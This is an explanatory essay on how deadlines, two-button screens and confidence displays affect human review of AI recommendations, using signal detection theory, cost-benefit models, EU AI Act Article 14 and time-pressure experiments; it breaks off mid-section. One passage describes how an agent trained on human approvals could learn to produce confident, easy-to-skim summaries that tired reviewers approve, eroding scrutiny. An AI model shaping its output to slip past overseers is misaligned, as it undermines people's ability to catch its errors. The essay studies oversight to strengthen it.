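# How interface deadlines and binary choices shape human override of AI recommendations

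## What overriding an AI means and how scrutiny is measured

Human override of AI means that a person can reject or change an AI system's recommendation before it takes effect. Hospitals, banks, employers and software teams use it as a safeguard, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines such oversight as deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system, in which people monitor the system and intervene when they judge it necessary.

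A reviewer at a bank might see an AI's recommendation to release a payment, along with a confidence score of 92%, a thirty-second countdown, and two buttons, Approve and Reject. If she presses neither in time, the payment goes out anyway.

Three features of this screen could affect how carefully she checks. The deadline limits how much evidence she can gather, and the timeout default decides every case she doesn't reach in time. This default is what the system does if nobody answers. With only two buttons, she can't say that the payment is probably fine but someone should ring the customer. The confidence display (any number, word or colour that tells the user how sure the AI is) may draw her attention to doubtful cases or lead her to stop checking. How much she should rely on it depends on its calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the AI is right. If the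 score is well calibrated, about 92 of every 100 recommendations scored at 92% are correct.

Any of these features might make her approve more often, but that does not mean they make her worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Many of the usual statistics cannot show whether they do.

### Four outcomes

The recommendation is either sound or faulty, and the reviewer either accepts or rejects it.

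| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound recommendation** | Correct acceptance | False alarm (under-reliance) |
| **Faulty recommendation** | Miss (over-reliance) | Hit |

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and found that 13 measured over-reliance but only 8 measured under-reliance. This gap matters because a reviewer can eliminate over-reliance by rejecting every recommendation. According to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, Parasuraman and Riley drew the same distinction in 1997, between misuse and disuse of automation.

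Automation bias is one possible cause of over-reliance. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes Mosier and colleagues, who defined it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They distinguished commission errors, in which people follow a machine's wrong instruction, from omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't alert them. At the bank, releasing a fraudulent payment on the AI's advice is a commission error.

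Rubber-stamping means approving something without examining it. *Check the box!*, which is about AI in hiring, describes recruiters who accept a recommendation without reviewing the applicant's data, so the human control required by law is only nominal. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly distinguishes a symbolic gesture from oversight that has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes.

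Over-reliance and rubber-stamping can occur separately. A reviewer who studies a payment for the full thirty seconds and still misses a well-hidden fraud has over-relied on the AI but has not rubber-stamped the payment. A colleague who approves a sound payment without reading it has rubber-stamped it, even though the decision is correct.

The four outcomes also leave out what the person would have decided alone. Someone who accepts a faulty recommendation may have been about to make the same mistake anyway. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected an answer from participants before showing the advice and another afterward. Researchers can then count how often participants abandoned a correct answer after wrong advice, and how often they fixed a wrong answer after correct advice. However, few approval screens collect a first answer, and giving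 one may itself make people think harder.

### Why an approval rate proves little

Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A diligent reviewer would also approve 97% of the requests if 97% were sound, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

An approval rate doesn't show whether a reviewer caught the faulty recommendations. Suppose that 30 recommendations in 1,000 are faulty. One reviewer examines them all and rejects those 30, while another rejects 30 at random and catches, on average, about one faulty recommendation. Both have approved 97%. The agreement fraction, which is the share of decisions in which people agree with the AI, and the switch fraction, which is the share in which they change their first answer after seeing the advice, have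 the same problem because neither takes account of whether the advice was right. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, eight used the agreement fraction and eight used the switch fraction.

Counting only the errors that people catch is also a poor measure of scrutiny, because someone who blocks everything catches every error. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) reports results from a browser game in which players approve or deny an AI agent's commands under time pressure. About 35% of players caught every dangerous command, but some of them did so by blocking everything. Only 21% caught every dangerous command while blocking at most one in five of the safe ones.

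### Sensitivity and criterion

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that effective oversight depends on people reliably detecting errors. They analyse this using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people decide whether a faint signal is present amid noise. In oversight, the signal is a fault. Langer and colleagues separate a reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well she can detect errors, from her response bias, which is her tendency to report an error given the evidence she perceives. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect either one. Their account covers unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, but scoring a reviewer on unfairness is harder because somebody must first choose a standard of fairness.

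The arithmetic needs two proportions. H, the hit rate, is the share of faulty recommendations that the reviewer rejects. F, the false-alarm rate, is the share of sound recommendations that she rejects. Then:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into standard-normal units, so Z(0.50) is 0, Z(0.84) is about 1 and Z(0.16) is about −1. The symbol d′ stands for sensitivity and c for the criterion.

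In the theory, each recommendation gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Faulty recommendations usually give more than sound ones, but the amounts overlap. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out the basic version, in which the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for sound recommendations and one for faulty ones, and d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The reviewer rejects any recommendation whose evidence of a fault exceeds a threshold. The criterion, c, is the position of that threshold measured from the midpoint between the curves. A higher c means that she needs more evidence before rejecting a recommendation, so she rejects fewer.

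Suppose two reviewers each handle 2,000 recommendations, of which 100 are faulty. Reviewer A rejects 60% of the faulty recommendations and 10% of the sound ones. Z(0.60) is 0.25 and Z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.5 and c is about 0.5. Reviewer B rejects 25% of the faulty recommendations and 1.4% of the sound ones. Z(0.25) is −0.67 and Z(0.014) is −2.20, so d′ is again about 1.5, but c is about 1.4.

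| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Approval rate | 87.5% | 97.4% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted | 40 | 75 |
| Sound recommendations rejected | 190 | 27 |
| Decisions that are correct | 88.5% | 94.9% |

Reviewers A and B are equally able to tell faulty recommendations from sound ones, yet B lets through nearly twice as many errors. B also scores higher on plain accuracy, the measure reported in 16 of the 22 reviewed experiments, because approving more recommendations usually raises accuracy when faults are rare. Someone who approved all 2,000 without reading them would be right 95% of the time and narrowly beat both reviewers.

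It does not follow that B is negligent. Where the line ought to sit depends on how common faults are and on what each kind of mistake costs. In the equal-width model, a reviewer minimises the expected cost of her mistakes by rejecting whenever the evidence favours a fault by more than this ratio:

(share sound ÷ share faulty) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Evidence that falls exactly on the line is e^(c × d′) times as likely to come from a faulty recommendation as from a sound one. If 5% of recommendations are faulty, A's line is right when a miss is roughly nine times as bad as a false alarm, and B's is right when a miss is about twice as bad. A's line looks more sensible at a bank, where a false alarm may mean a short delay and a miss may mean a stolen deposit. B's might suit a programmer who must approve hundreds of harmless commands.

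Reviewers can also err by rejecting correct recommendations. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models, rather than people, reviewed recommendations that were either correct or contained a planted error. Taken together, the models caught at least 99% of the errors. But one of them wrongly rejected 58% of the correct recommendations when it saw no account of how the recommender had checked its work, and 96% when it saw the most elaborate account. That model would have looked close to perfect if only the share of errors caught had been measured.

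Comparing c across studies requires care because researchers count different things as a hit. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use the same two formulas but count spotting a theme in a word puzzle as a hit. In their results, a lower c means participants were more ready to say the theme was there, whatever the AI recommended.

A reviewer who catches ten faults out of ten has no d′ until someone adjusts the figures, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. The usual correction, which Chen and colleagues applied, adds half a case to the count and one to the total, turning 10 out of 10 into 10.5 out of 11. With so few cases, the correction affects d′ a good deal. A hit can also be luck, so Chen and colleagues checked the reasons the models gave. In 98% of hits, the models named the requirement that the recommendation had violated.

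People can also notice a fault without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. They gave low agreement scores to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs (d′ about 1.1, c about 0.7). Yet they revised their own ratings about as often after planted errors (21%) as after correct outputs (17%). A d′ computed from what people say about a recommendation may therefore differ a lot from one computed from what they do next.

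Researchers also can't substitute signs of effort for these measures. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that produced correct work, visible failures or silent defects. The experimenters recorded gaze, physiological signals and interaction logs. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident, and some had run checks too generic to expose them. Time spent and files opened show that someone looked at the work, but they don't show that the person could have found the fault.

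### Weight of advice

Some recommendations are numbers, and a person can move part of the way towards a number. Researchers then often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Say a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells. The AI suggests 60%, and she settles on 50%. Her weight of advice is (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40), or 0.5. A value of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it entirely. If she had moved to 35%, away from the AI's estimate, the value would have been −0.25.

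*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research found people move only about 30% of the way towards advice on average, while general practitioners who received AI assessments of cancer risk moved about 54%. Moving halfway (a weight of 0.5) is generally reasonable if the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate, so it is not evidence of undue deference.

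The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero, and erratic when the two are close. A pathologist who starts at 58%, sees 60% and ends at 61% gets a weight of 1.5 for a trivial adjustment. Many researchers clip such values to the range from 0 to 1, which can hide the true size of the effect, as Rosbach and colleagues point out. An alternative formula that uses absolute differences stays within that range but doesn't show whether the person moved toward or away from the advice. If the advice is 60%, moving from 40% to 45% and moving from 40% to 30% both score 0.25.

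The larger problem is that the calculation does not include the true value. Moving from 40% to 50% is an improvement if the true value is 55% and a mistake if it is 35%. Rosbach and colleagues therefore count automation bias separately, as cases where inaccurate AI advice overturns an initially correct estimate.

### Why studies plant errors

All of this requires knowing which recommendations were faulty. A company's records contain every approval and rejection, but the faults that reviewers missed may never be discovered, so nobody can calculate H from the records alone. Experimenters solve this problem by planting errors among sound recommendations and scoring how people respond to each.

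How researchers plant errors, and how often, affects the result. Chen and colleagues always showed reviewers the evidence that exposed the error, so that no miss could be due to missing information. Their results therefore do not apply to concealed errors. About 34% of the commands in Wauters's game were threats and the players knew it was a test, so they had good reason to reject commands far more readily than a programmer at work. Anthropic showed each of its paid testers only one dangerous command, partway through a session. This is closer to real conditions, but Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate for the same testers, so d′ and c cannot be calculated.

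Regulators face a similar choice when testing human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments that test whether overseers detect erroneous outputs. A checklist might include whether the overseer has a stop button and has heard about automation bias. It is cheap, but reviewer B could pass it easily. An experiment would show that B accepts 75 of every 100 errors, but experiments cost far more, and their results may not carry over from one workplace to another.

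People sometimes disagree about what counts as a fault. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 actions of AI agents as risky or not, and they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If competent reviewers would dispute whether a planted error is an error, part of what looks like poor sensitivity is disagreement with the answer key.

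## Four views on why people approve bad recommendations

Suppose a bank plants errors among its AI's recommendations and finds that a reviewer accepts 75 of every 100 planted errors. The right response depends on why she accepts them. The screen may discourage thought, in which case a better screen would help. She may have learned that checking is rarely worth the effort. The AI may be better at the job than she is, in which case the bank should stop asking her about routine payments. Or perhaps nobody in her position could catch these errors reliably, and the responsibility lies with the managers who bought the system and assigned her to review its recommendations. Researchers have defended all four explanations, and more than one can be true of the same reviewer.

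### The screen discourages thinking

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to decide, even when unsure, and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you propose to do, gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. In a poll during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. Miller argues that most decision-support software nevertheless works like Bluster because its designers assume that people will weigh a recommendation and its explanation before acting.

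Miller objects that a recommendation changes the question people ask. A doctor normally thinks of several possible causes for a set of symptoms, looks for evidence for and against each, and settles on the most likely. Once the software has named a diagnosis, she starts asking why it chose that one. She may then look only for evidence that supports it, an error known as fixation, and an explanation of the software's reasoning doesn't widen her search. Under Miller's alternative, which he calls evaluative AI, the software presents evidence without recommending anything. At the bank, it might show that the payee's account is a week old, which is suspicious, and that the amount matches an earlier invoice, which is reassuring. The reviewer would decide how to weigh the two.

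All this assumes that people can do the thinking if the design lets them. Miller cites 2021 experiments in which Buçinca and colleagues slightly reduced over-reliance through cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept advice. In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of evaluative AI. People shown evidence for and against each hypothesis decided more accurately and relied less on the AI than people shown a recommendation, although under-reliance rose slightly. In an experiment with many wrong recommendations, people can become more accurate just by rejecting recommendations more often, so the result doesn't prove that sensitivity improved.

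Miller disagrees with researchers who conclude that good design should suppress fast, intuitive thinking in favour of slow, deliberate thinking. He cites a study of diagnosis in gastroenterology in which intuition clearly outperformed deliberate hypothesis-testing, and he argues that experts need their intuition to come up with likely options. If he is right, merely slowing experts down could take away some of what makes them useful.

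Miller limits his proposal, evaluative AI, to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where people have time to explore the options. That excludes a programmer who approves hundreds of commands a day. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that evaluative AI also takes more mental effort and that decision makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation.

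Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, examine human oversight of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and send approval prompts asking permission for single actions. The user wants the task finished but is also supposed to guard against harm. To judge a command properly, she has to keep in mind the agent's plan, what it has already done and what the command could set off later, and current interfaces give her little help with this. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because repeated prompts produce approval fatigue and long use of automation erodes the skills a person needs to spot a fault.

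They also describe a potential feedback loop. If developers count approvals as successes and train an agent on them, the agent may start producing confident, easy-to-skim summaries, because tired people approve those. This would make scrutiny harder without anyone intending it.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that agents ask for explicit verification before consequential steps, sometimes offering several options instead of one action to accept or reject. Beyond the interface, they suggest that employers give reviewers breaks and rotate them to limit fatigue from hours of approvals, and plant known errors to check whether they are still paying attention. Critics might reply that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent needs authorisation for actions in a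 plan that is already running. This difference explains why reviewing an agent's actions is harder, but not why people couldn't learn to do it with practice. Their better answer is that agents may be changing too fast for people to catch up.

### People check when it pays

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain from checking, though not always consciously, and accept the answer when checking isn't worth the trouble. In their view, over-reliance is not an unavoidable weakness of human thinking. They give the example that few people send the suggested automatic reply to an important email from their boss.

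Designers had hoped that people would catch more of an AI's errors if it explained its answers, but experiments mostly found that they didn't. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that checking the explanations in those experiments took about as much work as doing the task. For example, someone who must read a whole passage to check the AI's answer about it could answer the question herself with about the same effort. In their own experiments, in which people solved mazes with a simulated AI, over-reliance fell when explanations were easier to check and when correct answers paid more.

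They set out the argument in words, but it fits in a short formula. Let p be the chance that a recommendation is faulty and q the chance that checking finds the fault. L is the loss that the reviewer avoids by not accepting a faulty recommendation, r is the cost to her of rejecting it, and k is the cost of checking. If she approves without checking, her expected loss is p × L. If she checks, she always pays k. When there is a fault, she finds it with probability q and pays r, or misses it and loses L. Her expected cost is then k + p × [q × r + (1 − q) × L]. Checking is the cheaper course when

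p × q × (L − r) > k

This version assumes that checking never leads her to reject a sound recommendation. False alarms would make checking less attractive still.

Suppose that 1% of recommendations are faulty, a check costs 2 and finds 80% of faults, a missed fault costs 200, and rejecting a recommendation costs nothing. The expected gain from a check is 0.01 × 0.8 × 200, or 1.6, which is less than its cost. Over 1,000 recommendations, a reviewer who checked every one would catch eight of the ten faults, but she would spend 2,000 to save 1,600. It is therefore rational for her to skip the checks.

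| | Expected gain from a check | Fault rate above which checking pays |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.6 | 1.25% |
| Deadline halves q to 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.5% |
| Rejecting costs 50 | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| Both changes | 0.6 | 3.3% |

A deadline makes checking less worthwhile because a hurried check finds fewer faults. But it also limits how long a check can take, so k may fall too. If k were only 0.7 for a quick glance that still found 40% of faults, the glance would be worth making, since the gain is 0.8.

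The burden of rejecting a recommendation, r, depends partly on which buttons the interface offers. If the reviewer can only approve or stop the payment, stopping it may mean facing an angry customer, filling in a form and explaining the decision to a manager. A third button for having a colleague call the customer would lower r and make more checks worthwhile.

L is the loss as the reviewer feels it, so a choice that is rational for her may be bad for her employer. Suppose a missed fraud costs the bank 2,000 but costs her the equivalent of 200 in embarrassment and lost bonus. A check that costs 2 then gains the bank 16 but gains her only 1.6, so she has no reason to make it. She also acts on the fault rate she believes in, and once she has stopped checking, she has few chances to find out if she is wrong. Planting errors could help. If the bank added one planted error per 100 recommendations,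 and missing one hurt her as much as missing a real fraud, her gain from a check would rise to about 3.2.

Skipping some checks can look like a loss of ability. Reviewer A in the previous section rejected 60% of faulty recommendations and 10% of sound ones. If she starts approving every second payment unread, those rates fall to 30% and 5%. Her d′ drops from 1.5 to 1.1 and her c rises from 0.5 to 1.1, even though she still judges the payments she reads as well as before.

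The formula also supports showing reviewers the AI's confidence. With a well-calibrated score of 92%, the chance of a fault is 8% and a check gains 12.8, so the reviewer should check. At 99.5% a check gains 0.8, so she should skip it. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, but that this did little harm. More often, they erred by giving the AI too little weight because they were overconfident in their own judgement. However, they saw probabilities and made their own classifications, so the result may not apply to a reviewer with an Approve button.

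One objection to the cost-benefit account is that it can make almost any behaviour look rational after the fact, because nobody can see a reviewer's k or L. Vasconcelos and colleagues partly meet this objection by changing the costs and rewards and predicting the results. Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. Users may be saving their effort for decisions that matter more, or a written plan may give them more to think about than a single command does. They may also reject sound plans because they have changed their minds about what they want.

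### Deferring is often right

People who approve nearly everything may be responding sensibly to a system that is usually right. Of the 250 recommendations that reviewer A rejected, only 60 were faulty, so 76% of her overrides were mistakes. If rejecting a sound recommendation is as harmful as approving a faulty one, the bank would do better without her review.

The best-known evidence for this view is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. It compared people working with an AI against the better of the two working alone. On average, the combination scored roughly a quarter of a standard deviation lower (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Combinations did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and fell short of the AI alone when it outperformed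 people.

Most of those experiments used AI that predates today's generative models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that could also be compared with the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

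So newer models have not removed the shortfall, but neither average shows what would happen in a particular workplace, because results varied enormously between experiments. The comparison is also demanding, because an organisation can't know whether its staff or its AI is better without testing them separately. The averages also don't show how well people catch rare, disastrous errors. A reviewer who spoils twenty good decisions and prevents one catastrophe lowers the accuracy figure but may still be worth employing.

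Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it fits Agarwal and colleagues' proposal to let the AI decide the cases it is confident about and send the uncertain ones to people. In their study, participants who saw the AI's confident predictions were less accurate on those cases than the AI alone. They estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from mid-2026, the best arrangement would still send some cases to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. Anthropic divides the work similarly in Claude Code, where an automated check now handles routine approvals by default, although the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

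Mitchell and colleagues reject the stronger claim that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They argue that this claim relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them. People who want to automate routine approvals can agree with this, but they need a reliable way to tell which cases are routine, because a system that is confidently wrong will classify some of its worst errors as routine.

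### The power to override cannot bear the responsibility

A reviewer may fail for reasons she can't control, even though her presence may be what made it acceptable to use the system. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents, from draft laws to the manuals of risk-assessment tools. Some restrict fully automated decisions, while others call for human discretion or demand "meaningful" oversight. Green concludes that people can't reliably do what any of these policies expect.

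He points to a contradiction in the job. A government usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do. It then asks the same staff to notice when the algorithm is wrong, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. Staff can trust the algorithm too much or too little. Police in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants, which raised detention rates.

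Green's second criticism is that oversight makes bad systems easier to adopt and their failures easier to blame on someone junior. In one case, Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green agrees that the officers could have investigated more carefully, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to deploy the system.

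Courts can make the same mistake. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, because it can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

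Green accepts that better design could help, and he sees promise in cognitive forcing and in tools that give no recommendation. But he expects these improvements to have a limit, because even a perfect overseer could correct only a system's errors. If the system is unjust when it works properly, having an overseer makes it harder to oppose. He would instead require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that people can perform the proposed oversight, and to win public approval for that justification. He does not object to mostly automated decisions where the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, so on those cases he agrees with the people who want to automate routine approvals.

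His remedy applies before a system goes into use, so it can't stop a particular bad payment later. Someone or something still has to check individual decisions where errors would be serious.

#### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses some of Green's criticisms. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers (the companies that develop AI systems) must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with suitable interface tools. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A provider that supplied an Approve button but no way to examine the evidence would have trouble meeting that standard.

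The Act requires only that providers make it possible for overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily. Green cites research in which this bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify, which suggests that awareness won't be enough. Article 14 also sets no minimum decision time, caseload limit, or rule about timeout defaults.

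Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that it gives the duty to enable awareness of automation bias to the wrong party. Providers have that duty, while deployers must choose competent overseers. But the overseers work for deployers, and the way an organisation runs its oversight can also cause automation bias. They also argue that enforcement will be difficult, because to prove that an overseer deferred too much, an authority would often need to know what the right decision was, and for many decisions nobody knows.

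For remote biometric identification, which includes some uses of facial recognition, Article 14 also requires two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law, so a European police force in Detroit's position might not need a second person to verify the match.

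None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education and asylum, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Most systems already in use by then will fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Providers also lack most of the technical standards they would follow to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists one standard, on quality management, as published and the rest as still in development.

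### What each view predicts

The four views lead to different expectations about the bank's screen.

| | Time limit | Only two options | Confidence display | Enforced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The screen discourages thinking** | People fall back on the AI's answer, so d′ falls | People stop considering alternatives; evidence for and against would raise d′ | A high score beside a recommendation strengthens fixation | People catch more faults, but dislike the design |
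| **People check when it pays** | Fewer checks, except where stakes are high or a quick look is enough | Matters if rejecting is costly; a cheap third option brings more checks | Checks move to low-scoring cases, so people miss confident errors | Helps if it makes checking cheaper; otherwise people wait it out |
| **Deferring is often right** | Little harm where the AI is better, and perhaps fewer bad overrides | Matters less than which cases reach a person | Best used to decide which cases to automate | People reject more sound advice, and accuracy falls where the AI is better |
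| **Overriding cannot bear the responsibility** | More time helps somewhat, but not enough | A third button doesn't let the reviewer question the system itself | People may still misjudge which scores to trust | Some improvement, up to a limit; the system becomes easier to defend |

An experimenter could test whether the screen or the incentive matters more by raising the reward for catching a fault while keeping the screen the same. Reviewers who ration their effort should catch more. Reviewers who have fixed on the AI's answer should improve much less, because they don't realize they have stopped looking. A compulsory pause is a less clear test because it changes the screen and also, as Vasconcelos and colleagues point out about cognitive forcing in general, the effort that thinking takes.

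A pause is more useful for testing whether reviewers were right to defer. If they then reject more faulty recommendations but no more of the sound ones, d′ has risen, which shows they were capable of closer scrutiny. If they reject more of both and d′ stays the same, only c has fallen. Green's argument would hold under either result, because he also asks who should answer for the errors that remain.

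## Do time limits make people defer to AI?

The bank's reviewer, with only a few seconds for each payment, might rely on the AI because she has no time to form her own view. She might also judge less well, approving more bad payments and stopping more good ones. Only the first is deference, although both let more fraud through. Experiments on time pressure have found both effects, and in some of them hurried people followed the advice less.

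### What a deadline does to a decision

Psychologists often use the drift-diffusion model to explain quick choices between two options. In this model, a person takes in evidence bit by bit, and each bit moves a running total towards one option or the other. She decides when the total reaches one of two boundaries, which here stand for accepting and rejecting the AI's recommendation. Because the evidence is noisy, the total sometimes reaches the wrong boundary.

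Let the reject boundary be at 0 and the accept boundary at a. The total starts at z, somewhere between them, and moves towards "accept" at an average rate of v, which is positive for sound recommendations and negative for faulty ones. If the noise has a size of 1, the chance that she accepts is

P(accept) = (1 − e^(−2vz)) ÷ (1 − e^(−2va))

Someone with no leaning starts halfway, at z = 0.5a. Seeing the AI's recommendation first moves the starting point towards "accept", for example to 0.6a. A deadline brings the boundaries closer together, because the person has to decide on less evidence. The table below uses v = 0.5 for sound recommendations and v = −0.5 for faulty ones.

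| | Faulty accepted | Sound accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline (a = 4, z = 0.6a) | 19% | 93% | 2.3 | 0.28 |
| Deadline (a = 2, z = 0.6a) | 36% | 81% | 1.2 | 0.26 |
| Deadline, and the advice pulls harder (a = 2, z = 0.8a) | 62% | 92% | 1.1 | 0.86 |

Halving the distance between the boundaries shortens the average decision by about 70%. The reviewer then accepts nearly twice as many faulty recommendations, but she also accepts fewer sound ones. Her sensitivity (d′) falls by almost half while her response bias (c) hardly changes, so the model predicts that she gets worse at telling faulty recommendations from sound ones, rather than simply deferring more. If 5% of recommendations were faulty, her approval rate would drop from 89% to 79%, and a manager who watched only that rate might think the deadline had made her stricter.

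The last row adds to the basic model the assumption that a hurried reviewer gives the advice more weight. With this assumption, she accepts 62% of the faulty recommendations and about as many sound ones as she did without a deadline, and her c triples, which is the pattern deference would produce in the data.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) suggests that time limits could make people defer to AI because a recommendation works as an anchor, a starting value from which people adjust as they think, and hurried people stop adjusting too soon. On this account, a deadline should also make people follow sound advice more, because they have less time to talk themselves out of it, whereas the drift-diffusion model predicts that they will follow sound advice less. Experimenters can distinguish the two accounts only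 if they report how people responded to sound advice, and many don't.

Some checking is more like a search. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) starts from a model in which people look at items one at a time and stop when they find their target. Someone who runs out of time without finding a fault has seen no fault, just like someone who finished and found nothing, so she is likely to approve. A deadline would then raise c even if she had no AI. So a higher c under time pressure is good evidence of deference only if people working without the AI don't show it too.

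Both models assume that the reviewer accepts less evidence when she has less time. If she requires as much as before, time will sometimes run out before she has decided, and the interface will apply the timeout default.

### When leaning on the aid pays off

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated aid. Participants under time pressure depended on the aid more than those who had longer to evaluate its recommendations. This improved results when the aid was highly reliable and hurt them when its reliability was low.

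According to a follow-up, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), people with plenty of time had tended to ignore a highly reliable aid, and they did worse than the aid would have done alone. People under time pressure followed its advice and did as well as the aid or better. The benefit of time pressure was smaller when targets were easy to find, probably because people can spot those at a glance and need advice less.

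Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey didn't find the same shift. They had 45 novices search X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, with either 5 or 10 seconds per image. For half of the 240 images, participants had an aid that was right 85% of the time, and its errors were mostly false alarms. Accuracy was 90.4% with 10 seconds and 83.7% with 5, while sensitivity, measured with a close relative of d′, fell from 2.81 to 1.96. The shorter limit reduced performance about as much with the aid as without it, and they found no sign that hurried participants depended on the aid more.

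They suggest that Rice's participants faced much tighter deadlines, which may have left them little choice but to follow the aid. They also point out that their own aid was only moderately reliable and that people did slightly better without it (88.3% correct against 86.3%), so it made sense not to rely on it. This second explanation fits the 10-second group better. The aid alone had a sensitivity of 2.59, below that group's 2.81 but well above the hurried group's 1.96. The hurried participants could have gained by following the aid more closely, but apparently they didn't do so.

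Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* describes a similar experiment, in which people searched for letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure lowered their sensitivity when they worked alone but not when they had a highly reliable aid. They searched less under time pressure and also when they had the aid, which suggests that they followed it without checking thoroughly. But they did worse with the aid than the aid did alone, with or without time pressure, so they must have overridden some of its correct advice.

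### What hurried people leave unchecked

The luggage experiment also shows what people skipped when they had less time. Participants saw each bag for a fifth of a second. The screen then turned grey, and they had to uncover the image piece by piece with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each bag they had looked at before deciding.
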